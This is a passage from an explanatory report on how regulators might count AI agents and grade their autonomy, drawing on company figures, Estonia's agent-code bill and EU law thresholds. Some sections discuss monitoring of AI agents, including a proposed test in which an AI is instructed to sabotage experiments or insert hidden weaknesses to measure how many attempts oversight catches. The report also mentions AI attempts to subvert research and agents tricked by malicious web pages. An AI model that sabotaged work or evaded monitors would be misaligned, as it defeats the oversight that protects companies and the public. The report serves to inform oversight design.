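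With these records, the school's software could produce an agent span for each of its five runs. A regulator could calculate agent-hours and the peak from these spans without reading any emails. A shared conversation label would show that all five runs belonged to the same job. Anthropic lacks this link for its API customers.

The count would depend on how carefully developers used the labels. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells its customers to give every agent in a workflow a unique name and to put the same conversation label on all its spans. In the publishing software Drupal, an existing label for an agent's thread is identical for a parent and its subagents, according to *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal from Drupal's developers. Anyone who counted those labels would count the school's main agent and its three subagents as one agent.

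OpenTelemetry still labels its rules for recording agent activity "Development", meaning they are also unfinished. It tells makers of older tools not to switch to the newer version by default, so two companies could follow the standard and still produce records that do not match. A law that relied on these records would have to specify the version, require operators to keep the records and give inspectors access.

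Privacy is less of an obstacle. According to OpenObserve, another monitoring company, the standard includes the text of prompts and responses only if the operator opts in. A regulator would not need that text to count agents, but would have to ask for it to grade autonomy as Anthropic did.

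## Counts and autonomy grades from inside AI companies

An AI company that uses its own agents internally can keep records on them that it can't keep on most of its customers' agents, because it controls both the model and the orchestration code. It can link requests into sessions and see which actions a person approved. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures of this kind about its own agents, the closest yet to a census of agents with autonomy grades.

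### Thirty thousand agents and an automation index

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents ran at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This figure excludes any agents on other internal platforms and all agents that customers run.

To grade autonomy, Anthropic uses an R&D Automation Index with levels from 0 to 5, based on Ho's proposal in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published by the research group Epoch AI. O\*NET is a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks, and the index likewise grades the work rather than who or what does it. Anthropic put 26% of the AI research work it measured at level 4, where AI leads the work, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so level 3 accounted for at least 64%.

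Lawmakers who used this index would have little choice about where to set a threshold. Level 3 would cover nearly all of Anthropic's measured research, and level 5 would cover none of it. Level 4 would separate some work from the rest, but its share grew more than 25-fold in about half a year. If lawmakers had chosen in February to require a review when 25% of a company's research reached level 4, the threshold would have seemed far off, but Anthropic would have crossed it before most legislatures could pass the bill. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

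The two figures can't be multiplied to find how many of the 30,000 agents were working at level 4. The index covers only research, while the platform may host other kinds of work, and a job that AI leads may involve many more subagents than one that a person leads.

### Claude as the grader

The percentages come from a sample of work, so they depend on what the sample contains and how Anthropic weights it. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 sampled tasks, which puts them at Level 4, and each takes ten agent-hours, while the other 74 take two agent-hours each. Level 4 then accounts for 26% of the tasks but 64% of the agent-hours. A 50% threshold would cover the company if the share were measured by agent-hours, but not if it were measured by number of tasks.

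Claude did much of the grading, which makes it practical to grade far more work than people could read. But small grading errors can matter a lot when one level contains most of the work. If Claude had graded one level 3 task in ten as level 4 and made no errors in the other direction, the true share at level 4 would be about 19% rather than 26%. The rise in that share since February is better evidence than its size, because a steady tendency to grade too high would have inflated the February figure too. That reasoning fails if Anthropic changed the version of Claude used for grading between the two measurements.

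An outside checker would need the full list of work from which Anthropic drew its sample, and the right to draw another sample. People who had not seen Claude's grades would grade some of the same work from the original records, and the checker would calculate how much more often their grades matched Claude's than chance would predict. Whenever a new model took over the grading, the checker would also have to have it regrade an old sample. These checks require access to confidential research, and a published percentage doesn't give a regulator that access.

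Anthropic said in September that it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measurements like these, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. In October it announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. These arrangements are voluntary, and companies also disclose most of the evidence in this area voluntarily. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public information on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

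### Oversight figures and their denominators

Anthropic's second set of measurements covers how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene in their actions. The main figures are coverage (how much of the agents' activity the company monitors), the share of actions blocked, and the number of human reviews a week. Each needs a denominator before anyone can compare it with another company's.

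Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a week. Automatic monitors cover 99% of them and block 0.1% of those they cover, and staff carry out 2,000 reviews. The monitors miss 100,000 actions and block 9,900. If staff review only blocked actions, they check about a fifth of those but only 0.02% of all actions. The company could truthfully advertise any of these figures. The coverage figure would also change if the company counted sessions instead of actions, and 99% would be poor if the missing 1% included all the actions of agents that could change the monitoring software.

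The share blocked is the hardest to interpret. A low figure could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitors rarely notice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment to help tell these apart. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses in a sealed copy of its research environment, then report what percentage of the attempts its oversight caught. The test can't show how often agents would try such things unprompted, and a sealed copy may differ from the real environment. But it would help readers interpret the share blocked, since 0.1% would be reassuring if the monitors catch nearly every attempt but worrying if they catch only half.

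Human review is also limited by how much people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. A rule requiring people to review all of an agent's output would therefore limit the number of agents as effectively as a cap.

### Six agent-hours for every employee-hour

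The same study, which Anthropic published in October, compares the hours that agents and employees worked. By August, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Within the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

The agents' side of the ratio comes from telemetry on AI use. A Chinese account, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, explains that the August figure excludes fully autonomous agents. Those agents do count towards an earlier milestone in March, when all of Anthropic's agents together first worked more hours than its staff. Comparing the March ratio of 1 to 1 with the August ratio of 6 to 1 would therefore underestimate the growth. The excluded agents also have the least human involvement, so a trigger based on autonomy would most need to cover them.

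Waiting time makes the ratio even harder to convert into a number of agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents in Claude sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. If the six hours are active work, sessions were open for a total of 30 hours for every hour an employee worked. If the six hours include waiting, agents were active for only 1.2 of them.

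The table gives a rough calculation of how much this matters. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Anthropic's staff at more than 3,500 in October, and the calculation uses 3,500 people who each work 40 hours a week.

| What counts as an agent-hour | Agent-hours per employee-hour | Average running, over the whole week | Average running, if all the work falls in office hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time only, if the published six hours include waiting | 1.2 | 1,000 | 4,200 |
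| The published ratio as it stands | 6 | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| All open sessions, if the published six hours exclude waiting | 30 | 25,000 | 105,000 |

So one published ratio is compatible with between 1,000 and 105,000 interactive agents running at once. Anthropic's separate count of 30,000 falls inside that range, but it may include autonomous agents and could be a peak, so we can't tell from it which row is right.

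Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For a regulator, the waiting time could be a good sign, because an agent waiting for a person isn't acting. It could also mean people are overloaded. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", and someone in that position may approve requests just to clear the queue.

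The ratio would also make a poor trigger because it depends on the number of staff. If Anthropic hired another 3,500 people who used no agents, its ratio would fall from 6 to 3 even though it ran as many agents as before.

### How OpenAI counts

OpenAI published a similar ratio for its research organisation in September. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the company divided its agents' running time into eight-hour days and got 3.1 agent workdays for each human one. That is 24.8 agent-hours per researcher per day, or slightly more than one agent running around the clock. Anthropic's ratio of 19 to 1 would come to 152 agent-hours for an eight-hour day, or about six agents around the clock.

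Anthropic's researchers may really use six times as many agent-hours, but part of the gap could come from how each company counts pauses, subagents and agents that start by themselves. A regulator who applied the same threshold to both published ratios might therefore be comparing the companies' counting methods.

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which set out its September figures, OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Such an intern's work might fall at several levels on Anthropic's index, depending on who planned the work.

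In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. This measure combines capability with autonomy, much like the tests that Feng and colleagues proposed, because a task doesn't count as completed without help if the agent gets stuck or asks a question.

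The tasks are real, so they are less tidy than METR's tests, but researchers choose which ones to hand over. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a company gave its agents equal numbers of these two tasks, they would complete 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were the harder kind, they would complete 38.5%. A company could therefore cross a 50% threshold without changing its agents, and the rate might even fall because researchers trusted the agents with harder work.

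OpenAI also measures agent use in dollars. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000. Spending is easy to audit and automatically includes subagents, but falling prices lower it even when agents do the same amount of work.

### What researchers would measure instead

In March, before either company published its figures, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. None is a count of running agents. The closest is the distribution of compute, which would show whether a company was shifting its computers from training models to running them internally. A company can measure this without deciding whether a subagent counts as an agent, though it would need a way to classify what each computer is doing.

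Their metric closest to an autonomy grade is a permission list, which sets out the actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none. For example, a company might let agents start small experiments without approval, require one person's approval for large ones, and require two people's approval for any change to security software. A regulator could read the list before the agents acted and check it against the settings in the orchestration code. Like Zheng and colleagues' permitted levels at ExxonMobil, the list would show what agents may do rather than what they do, but it is more specific than a single grade.

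Chan and colleagues are ultimately concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that a company's AI research needs and the oversight it gets. More agents can widen the gap by producing more work for people to check, or narrow it if some of them do the checking. Two companies with 30,000 agents each could therefore have very different gaps, depending on how many defects reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues would measure this directly by tracking what proportion of AI-written code and analysis later proved faulty under each level of oversight. They rank this metric among the most laborious for companies to collect.

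They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the more sensitive metrics, including compute distribution, AI involvement in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. Governments might receive only industry totals, which would help lawmakers follow a trend but could not trigger a duty for any one company.

### METR's assessment and the redacted evidence

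The most thorough outside study of these questions so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which can't be determined from a count of agents or an autonomy grade. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

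METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, which showed progress 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

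Eleven weeks of unusually good access produced an estimate with a wide range. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. A count of agents should be easier to verify than AI's effect on the speed of research, because it requires logs rather than a judgement about what would have happened without AI. But an inspector would need enough access to find agents missing from the logs.

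Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

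Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because publishing a company's best research methods as evidence of rapid AI progress could speed up that progress. But it supports showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence rather than withholding it from everyone outside the company. Agents' start and stop times would probably reveal much less to a competitor than the data METR used.

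METR's work also shows how thresholds can fail even when outsiders have good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A reporting trigger could require a company to report whenever it might have crossed a threshold, but a gate needs a definite answer on whether the company has crossed it. METR's review came out on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, that was about 32 weeks of progress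 at the earlier rate.

### Agents at work before release

A rule that required approval only for public release would not cover nearly all the agents in these figures. A company can start using a new model internally as soon as it is good enough to help, while still testing it for customers. During that testing, the model may already be writing code, running experiments and helping to build its successor. If a regulator blocked the release, the company could still run thousands of agents on the model indefinitely. The rule could even encourage companies to keep models internal, because only released models would need approval.

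Internal models can also be more capable than public ones. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the benchmark data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. A regulator who tested only released models would have underestimated both what the company could do and how fast it was improving.

Companies can fairly object to requiring approval for all internal use, because they can't test a model for danger without running it, and some tests need many agents. A rule could exempt a small number of agents in a sealed environment and require review before a company goes further. A company might run 100 agents for testing without permission, but need approval before running 10,000 or letting any agent change the company's research code without a person's consent. The limit on the number of agents is a count, and the limit on code changes is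 a permission list. Both would apply before the wider use began, whereas a review at public release would come too late.

Counting agents is in some ways easier inside an AI company than elsewhere. One organisation runs both the model and the orchestration code, so there are fewer gaps between companies' logs and less risk of counting the same agent twice. A regulator would also have only a handful of companies to inspect.

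Almost nobody outside the company can see its agents. Staff at a school or a coach firm might notice an agent that emails them, but outsiders would not notice one that works only on its developer's own code. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, showed that large numbers of agents can be active without outsiders or the company itself noticing. An inspector therefore could not rely on the company's list of agents, even an honest one. The inspector would have to compare it with records that even unlisted agents leave, such as server load and the use of the company's passwords and access keys.

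## Registers and identifiers for agents

To find agents that a company has not declared, an inspector needs a list of those it has. A public register would provide one by legally requiring anyone who runs an agent to enter it, and a regulator could then count the entries. Estonia's government has approved a bill for an official register, but registration would be voluntary. Engineers have also built technical identifiers that let a website or an employer recognise an agent without a state register. Most of these schemes identify whoever is responsible for an agent, so they are better for tracing agents than for counting them.

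### Estonia's agent code

On the advice of a board on AI, Estonia's Prime Minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan on 17 June 2026 to create digital identities for AI agents. Under the plan, described in the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), people, companies and organisations could give an agent limited powers, such as permission to view data but not change it, or to act within a spending limit. Without this option, as Stan explains in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026), people have to hand over their whole digital identity to a bot that acts for them.

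The plan builds on a system that Estonians already use. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) explains that every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registries, banks and pharmacies all use to file their records. The code isn't secret, but nobody can use it to act for a person without that person's digital ID and passcodes. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in under their own code, and the system records who authorised them, what they may do and when their authority ends. If the company uses an AI agent instead, the system shows only the agent's owner.

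An agent code would let the software appear in those records. In the design Ilves described in August, the code would have the same format as a personal code but probably begin with a 9. A separate register would link the code to the agent's owner.

Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry, is responsible for the bill. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Vahtras (2026) argued in September for closing an "accountability gap" before businesses rely on agents. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, gives the minister's examples. People already let agents read their email, check their bank balances and buy flights, and may give them credit card details to do so. Vahtras considers this a security risk that the state should regulate. The flight example is only partly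 convincing, because an agent code would help with an Estonian tax office or bank that recognises it, but a foreign airline would probably still want a card number.

By October the plan had become narrower. The June version let both individuals and companies register, and one person could have several agents. Under the October version, only individuals can register at first, with one agent each, and the government will assess how that works before going further. The school that booked a trip could no longer register as an organisation.

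Public bodies had 12 days to comment on Estonia's draft law on AI agents. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised it while other ministries stayed silent, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in Estonia's Russian-language business press. The State Chancellery was the only government body that approved the draft by the deadline.

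Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, pointed out that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person with an ID card. An agent with weaker security and broad powers from its owner could make the whole system less secure.

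Ansper objects because the code is only an address. A bank that receives a payment order with an agent code can look up the owner, but the code doesn't prove that the owner's agent sent the order. People prove their identity with a card or phone and a PIN. An agent that works overnight can't wait for its owner to type a PIN, so it would need a key that it can use by itself. Someone who broke into the agent's computer, or tricked the agent with a malicious web page, might also be able to use the key.

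Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on AI agent codes on 12 November. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Public Information Act that would let people register a unique agent code. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026), its stated aims are to show whether a person or an agent took an action, and to keep agents' actions safe, controllable and tied to a particular person. Supporters called the plan bold, and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill needs approval from Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, to become law.

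### One code, any number of agents

The Estonian register would count people who had asked for a code. Vahtras has said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents their own identities. Ilves likewise describes the code as a digital twin of the person, linked to one or more agents. He cites Taavi Kotka, who notes that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a given day, but needs only one identity to entrust to them all.

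On that reading, "one agent per individual" means one code per individual. If 100,000 people registered, the total would be 100,000 even if each of them ran 24 agents, or 2.4 million in all. The firm with 40 employees, 120 sessions and 600 working contexts a day would account for between zero and 40 codes, depending on how many employees had one.

Lawmakers could take the limit literally and allow only one agent to run under each code. They would then have to decide whether a subagent breaks the rule, and someone would have to detect violations. A tax office that receives two requests under the same code, one second apart, can't tell whether the same agent sent both.

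A threshold could not use the number of codes someone has, since nobody would have more than one. The June plan would have let a company register, but it could have run ten thousand agents under a single code.

Records of how the codes are used would be more informative than the register itself. Estonian databases exchange information over X-Road, which carries several billion queries a year. If connected services logged the agent code with each request, the state could count agents' requests and see which codes were active on a given day. Those figures would measure actions and owners rather than agents, and would leave out any work that did not involve a connected service.

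### Identifiers for sessions and delegated powers

Researchers proposed more detailed identifiers before Estonia announced its plan. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. An identifier shows people or systems dealing with an agent that it is an agent, and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea and proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. Anyone who deals with that instance could use the ID to look up information about it. The company that deploys the system could issue the ID.

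*Severe control over AI agents*, a forum post that criticises and extends this proposal, compares an agent's ID to a phone number. But an ID issued for each session would be like a phone number that changes with every call.

Session IDs could be used to count activity, which an owner's code can't. The 40-person firm would need 120 a day, or 600 if each subagent also counted as an instance. At 600 a day, it would use 150,000 IDs over 250 working days. The issuer would have to record when each instance ended, or the total would soon mean little. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where AI systems could have a large impact, such as when they make payments or contact people. Limiting IDs to those cases would cost less, but the count would exclude every other agent.

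Services also need to know what an agent is allowed to do. South and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* that anyone dealing with an agent must be able to verify who delegated authority to it and exactly how far that authority extends. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* adds that the owner should be able to revoke that authority. It also finds that bearer tokens, digital passes that work for whoever holds them, offer limited support for lasting delegation and for audits.

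Bearer tokens can also hide subagents. If the school's main agent shared its token with the three subagents that wrote to the coach firms, every request would appear to come from the main agent. Under a delegation scheme, the main agent could instead give each subagent a narrower credential that allowed it to request a quote but not to pay. A service could then trace the subagent's authority back to the secretary, and it could count the subagents if the orchestration code issued a separate credential to each one.

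### Signed web traffic and company directories

Programs that visit a website usually send a line of text that names them, but any program can send any name. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that the web-security company Cloudflare has promoted since 2025, adds a signature that is much harder to fake:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
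2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and includes an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's private key recently signed a request to that site. OpenAI signs the traffic of its ChatGPT agent this way. If the school used that agent, each coach firm could confirm that its visitor came from OpenAI. The signature would not show which school had sent the visitor, or whether the three firms had dealt with one agent or three, because the key identifies OpenAI and not the session. Counting keys would at best give the number of operators that want websites to recognise their agents.

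Employers also identify agents to control which files and programs each one can open. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID adds agents to the directory where many companies already keep their employees' accounts. A company creates an agent's identity from a template, sets its permissions and can name a human sponsor who is responsible for it. A count of directory entries can overstate the number of agents in use, because an entry can remain long after people stop using the agent, or understate it, because one identity can cover many sessions.

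| Scheme | What it identifies | Who issues the identifier | When an agent starts another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian agent code | The owner | The state | Both can use the same code |
| Instance IDs, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose | One instance, such as a session | The company that deploys the system | A new ID, if a subagent counts as an instance |
| Delegation credentials, as South and colleagues propose | The owner, the agent and its powers | The owner, usually through a login service | A narrower credential, if the software creates one |
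| Web Bot Auth | The operator, or one of its products | The operator itself | Both can use the same key |
| Entra Agent ID | An agent that a company has set up | The company's own directory | The developer decides whether to create a new identity |

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what can happen when registration is free and nobody checks it. People told their agents to sign up, and the agents then posted and commented. By early February the site had 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that outsiders could read its database, and the firm's *Hacking Moltbook* (Nagli, 2026) reported that only about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 agents each.

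The average is probably a poor estimate of how many accounts a typical owner had. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register, so a short script could create millions of accounts. Nagli had announced that a single agent had registered 500,000 accounts for him. If all of those were in the total, they made up a third of it, and the remaining accounts came to about 59 per owner. Moltbook also had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI system, so a person with a simple script could post as an "agent".

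Neither figure shows how many agents were running. The larger one could include accounts that no agent ever used, and the smaller one is a count of people, some of whom may have run several agents at once. A register with one code per person, like Estonia's, would have had at most 17,000 entries for the same owners. Changing the registration rules could therefore change the total 88-fold, even if the agents did the same things.

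The flaw that Wiz found also illustrates Ansper's warning. The database contained the accounts' secret keys, so an outsider could have posted as any agent on the site. An investigator who looked up the account would have found an owner who had nothing to do with the post. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's report.

### Tracing owners and missing agents

Registration is most useful after something has gone wrong. If an agent files a false tax return under an Estonian agent code, the authorities can find its owner and check what the owner had allowed it to do. This is the "thin" identity that Arbel and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require agreement on what counts as one agent. But a permanent code reduces privacy, because anyone with access to several services' records can use it to link one person's activities across them. An ID that changes with each session would reveal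 less, if only the issuer could connect it to the owner.

A register must be complete to give an accurate count, but the agents that most worry regulators are among the least likely to be registered. Someone who plans to use agents for fraud has a reason not to register them. An unregistered agent that logs in with its owner's ID, or works inside the owner's browser, can look just like the owner. Providers could detect some of these agents through telemetry, but not those that run open-weight models on their owners' computers.

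A regulator could estimate how many owners are missing from the register by comparing it with an independent sample. Suppose 50,000 people have registered codes, and a shopping site identifies 1,000 customers who use agents from the way the agents behave. If 200 of those customers have codes, the register covers a fifth of the sample, which suggests about 250,000 owners in all. The true figure is probably higher, because people who disguise their agents from the site are also less likely to register. The regulator would still not know how many agents each owner runs.

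Compulsory registration would help if services refused agents without a code, since honest owners would then have a reason to get one. Such refusals would also give other owners a stronger reason to pass their agents off as people. A law could require registered owners to report agent-hours and peak concurrency from their logs, and the regulator could use the register to identify whom to ask for these figures.

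## Laws that already turn on a count or a level

A regulator can use a register to find out whom to ask for figures, but lawmakers have to specify which figures matter and what follows from them. They have done this many times for things other than agents. The closest example is the EU's AI Act, which lists autonomy and number of users among its criteria for stricter duties. Laws on online platforms, share trading and self-driving cars have been in use for longer, so companies have had more time to dispute or sidestep their thresholds.

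| Law | What it measures | Threshold | Who supplies the figure | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | A model's reach, autonomy and tools, among other things | 10,000 business users for one criterion | Mainly the model's provider | The Commission may impose extra duties |
| EU Digital Services Act | People who use a platform | 45 million a month | The platform | Risk assessments and audits |
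| EU financial law (MiFID II) | Messages sent to a trading venue | 2 or 4 a second | The trading firm, with estimates from the venue | A licence and detailed records |
| California's rules on testing autonomous vehicles | Level of driving automation | Level 3 | The maker | A permit and regular reports |

### How the AI Act can reach a model without counting compute

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. Under Article 51, a model enters this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A model also enters it if the European Commission decides, under Article 51(1)(b), that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

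Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account. The first four cover the model's size, its training data, its training compute, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The other three matter more for agents. In the original wording, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they are:

- **Criterion (e):** benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to".
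- **Criterion (f):** whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The law presumes this once the model is available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union".
- **Criterion (g):** the number of registered end-users, with no figure attached.

A model that reaches 10,000 business users does not enter the category automatically, because the presumption settles only criterion (f) and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria. The count is also a poor measure of agents, because a business counts once however many it runs. Ten thousand firms like the one with 40 employees could have two million agents running at peak and would trigger the presumption, while a single company with two million agents would add one to the total.

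Criterion (e) refers to a model's autonomy, although that depends heavily on how each customer deploys the model. The Commission could interpret the criterion as the most autonomy that a model can usefully support, which pre-release tests can partly measure. But the annex specifies no scale or level, so a provider can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on these criteria, and it has put off explaining them. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document from February listed the rules on designation criteria among the lower-priority tasks. The delay may have had little effect, since the largest models exceed the compute threshold anyway. But it means nobody knows how the Commission would weigh ten thousand business users against, say, a modest level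 of autonomy.

A designation would also be slow to undo. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new and detailed reasons. These requirements are reasonable for a fixed property such as the number of parameters, but a company can change its agents' approval settings in an afternoon.

Designation adds duties but does not by itself keep a model off the market. Since August 2026, however, the Commission's AI Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Soares (2026) explains in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The office began with a milder step, requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and notes that providers of systemic-risk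 models had extra questions to answer.

It is less clear whether these powers cover agents that a company runs only on its own premises. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher Soares interviewed, pointed out that the AI Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. Gori saw no consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing.

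### No category for agents

The AI Act has no category for agents, but it still regulates them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply. Nannini and colleagues regard the omission as deliberate, because a definition that ignores a system's design does not need rewriting whenever designs change.

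The rules for systems depend mainly on what a system is for. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of common uses, an agent that screens job applications counts as high-risk, and it would even if an employer ran only one and a person approved each step. An agent that writes and tests code is usually not high-risk, even if a company runs thousands without supervision. Most duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

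The European Commission states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating the models underlying agents. But it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and gives no example of a level of autonomy or a set of tools that would be decisive. The AI Act therefore already lets the Commission treat autonomy as a trigger, but does not provide a way to measure it.

### Turning reach into a number

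The other criteria, on users, have had more technical attention. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They propose that providers report each month how many users sent a model more than a set number of requests, a minimum that would exclude people who tried it once.

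Röttger and colleagues reject counting API keys (the codes that software uses to log in to a model) or requests, though both numbers are easier to collect. One customer can create many keys, use each with several models, and send millions of requests. But one customer may also represent many users. Suppose a travel company sells its booking agent to 300 schools and buys all its model responses through one account. The model's provider would count one user. Röttger and colleagues would have the travel company report its own 300 as well, for a total of 301, and they accept the extra one as a harmless double count.

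Setting the threshold was harder than choosing the unit, because there is almost no public information on how many users each model has in the EU. Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing any threshold. They expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users per provider, while the number of users would start to matter for a model's systemic risk only in the millions. The AI Act's figure of 10,000 counts businesses, not people, so it is not directly comparable with these numbers, but lawmakers chose it without such data. Anyone who wanted a threshold in agent-hours could also collect reports before setting it, since even less is known about the normal range for agents.

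Counting people suits the danger that Röttger and colleagues had in mind, a widely used model whose political or cultural bias slowly shifts its users' views. It suits agents less well. The study leaves out people who encounter a model's output without using the model, because including them would count nearly every internet user. The same rule would leave out the coach firms and the museum that dealt with the school's agent, although a mistaken booking would cost them money.

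### Forty-five million users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess their risks to society every year and pay for independent audits. Platforms publish their own user figures at least every six months.

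The law's preamble counts anyone who sees or hears content on the service during the month as a user, with or without an account. Platforms should count someone who uses both the website and the app only once "where possible". The law does not require them to track people in order to recognise them, so if someone visits a shopping site on her phone and then on an office computer without logging in, the shop may legitimately count two users.

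The preamble also lets platforms leave out automated visitors such as bots if they can do so without extra tracking, so two shops with the same traffic could publish different totals. Lawmakers wrote the rule when most bots copied web pages or posted spam, and it doesn't suit agents well. If a customer sends an agent with three subagents to buy shoes, the shop may miss the customer by excluding agents or count three people by including them.

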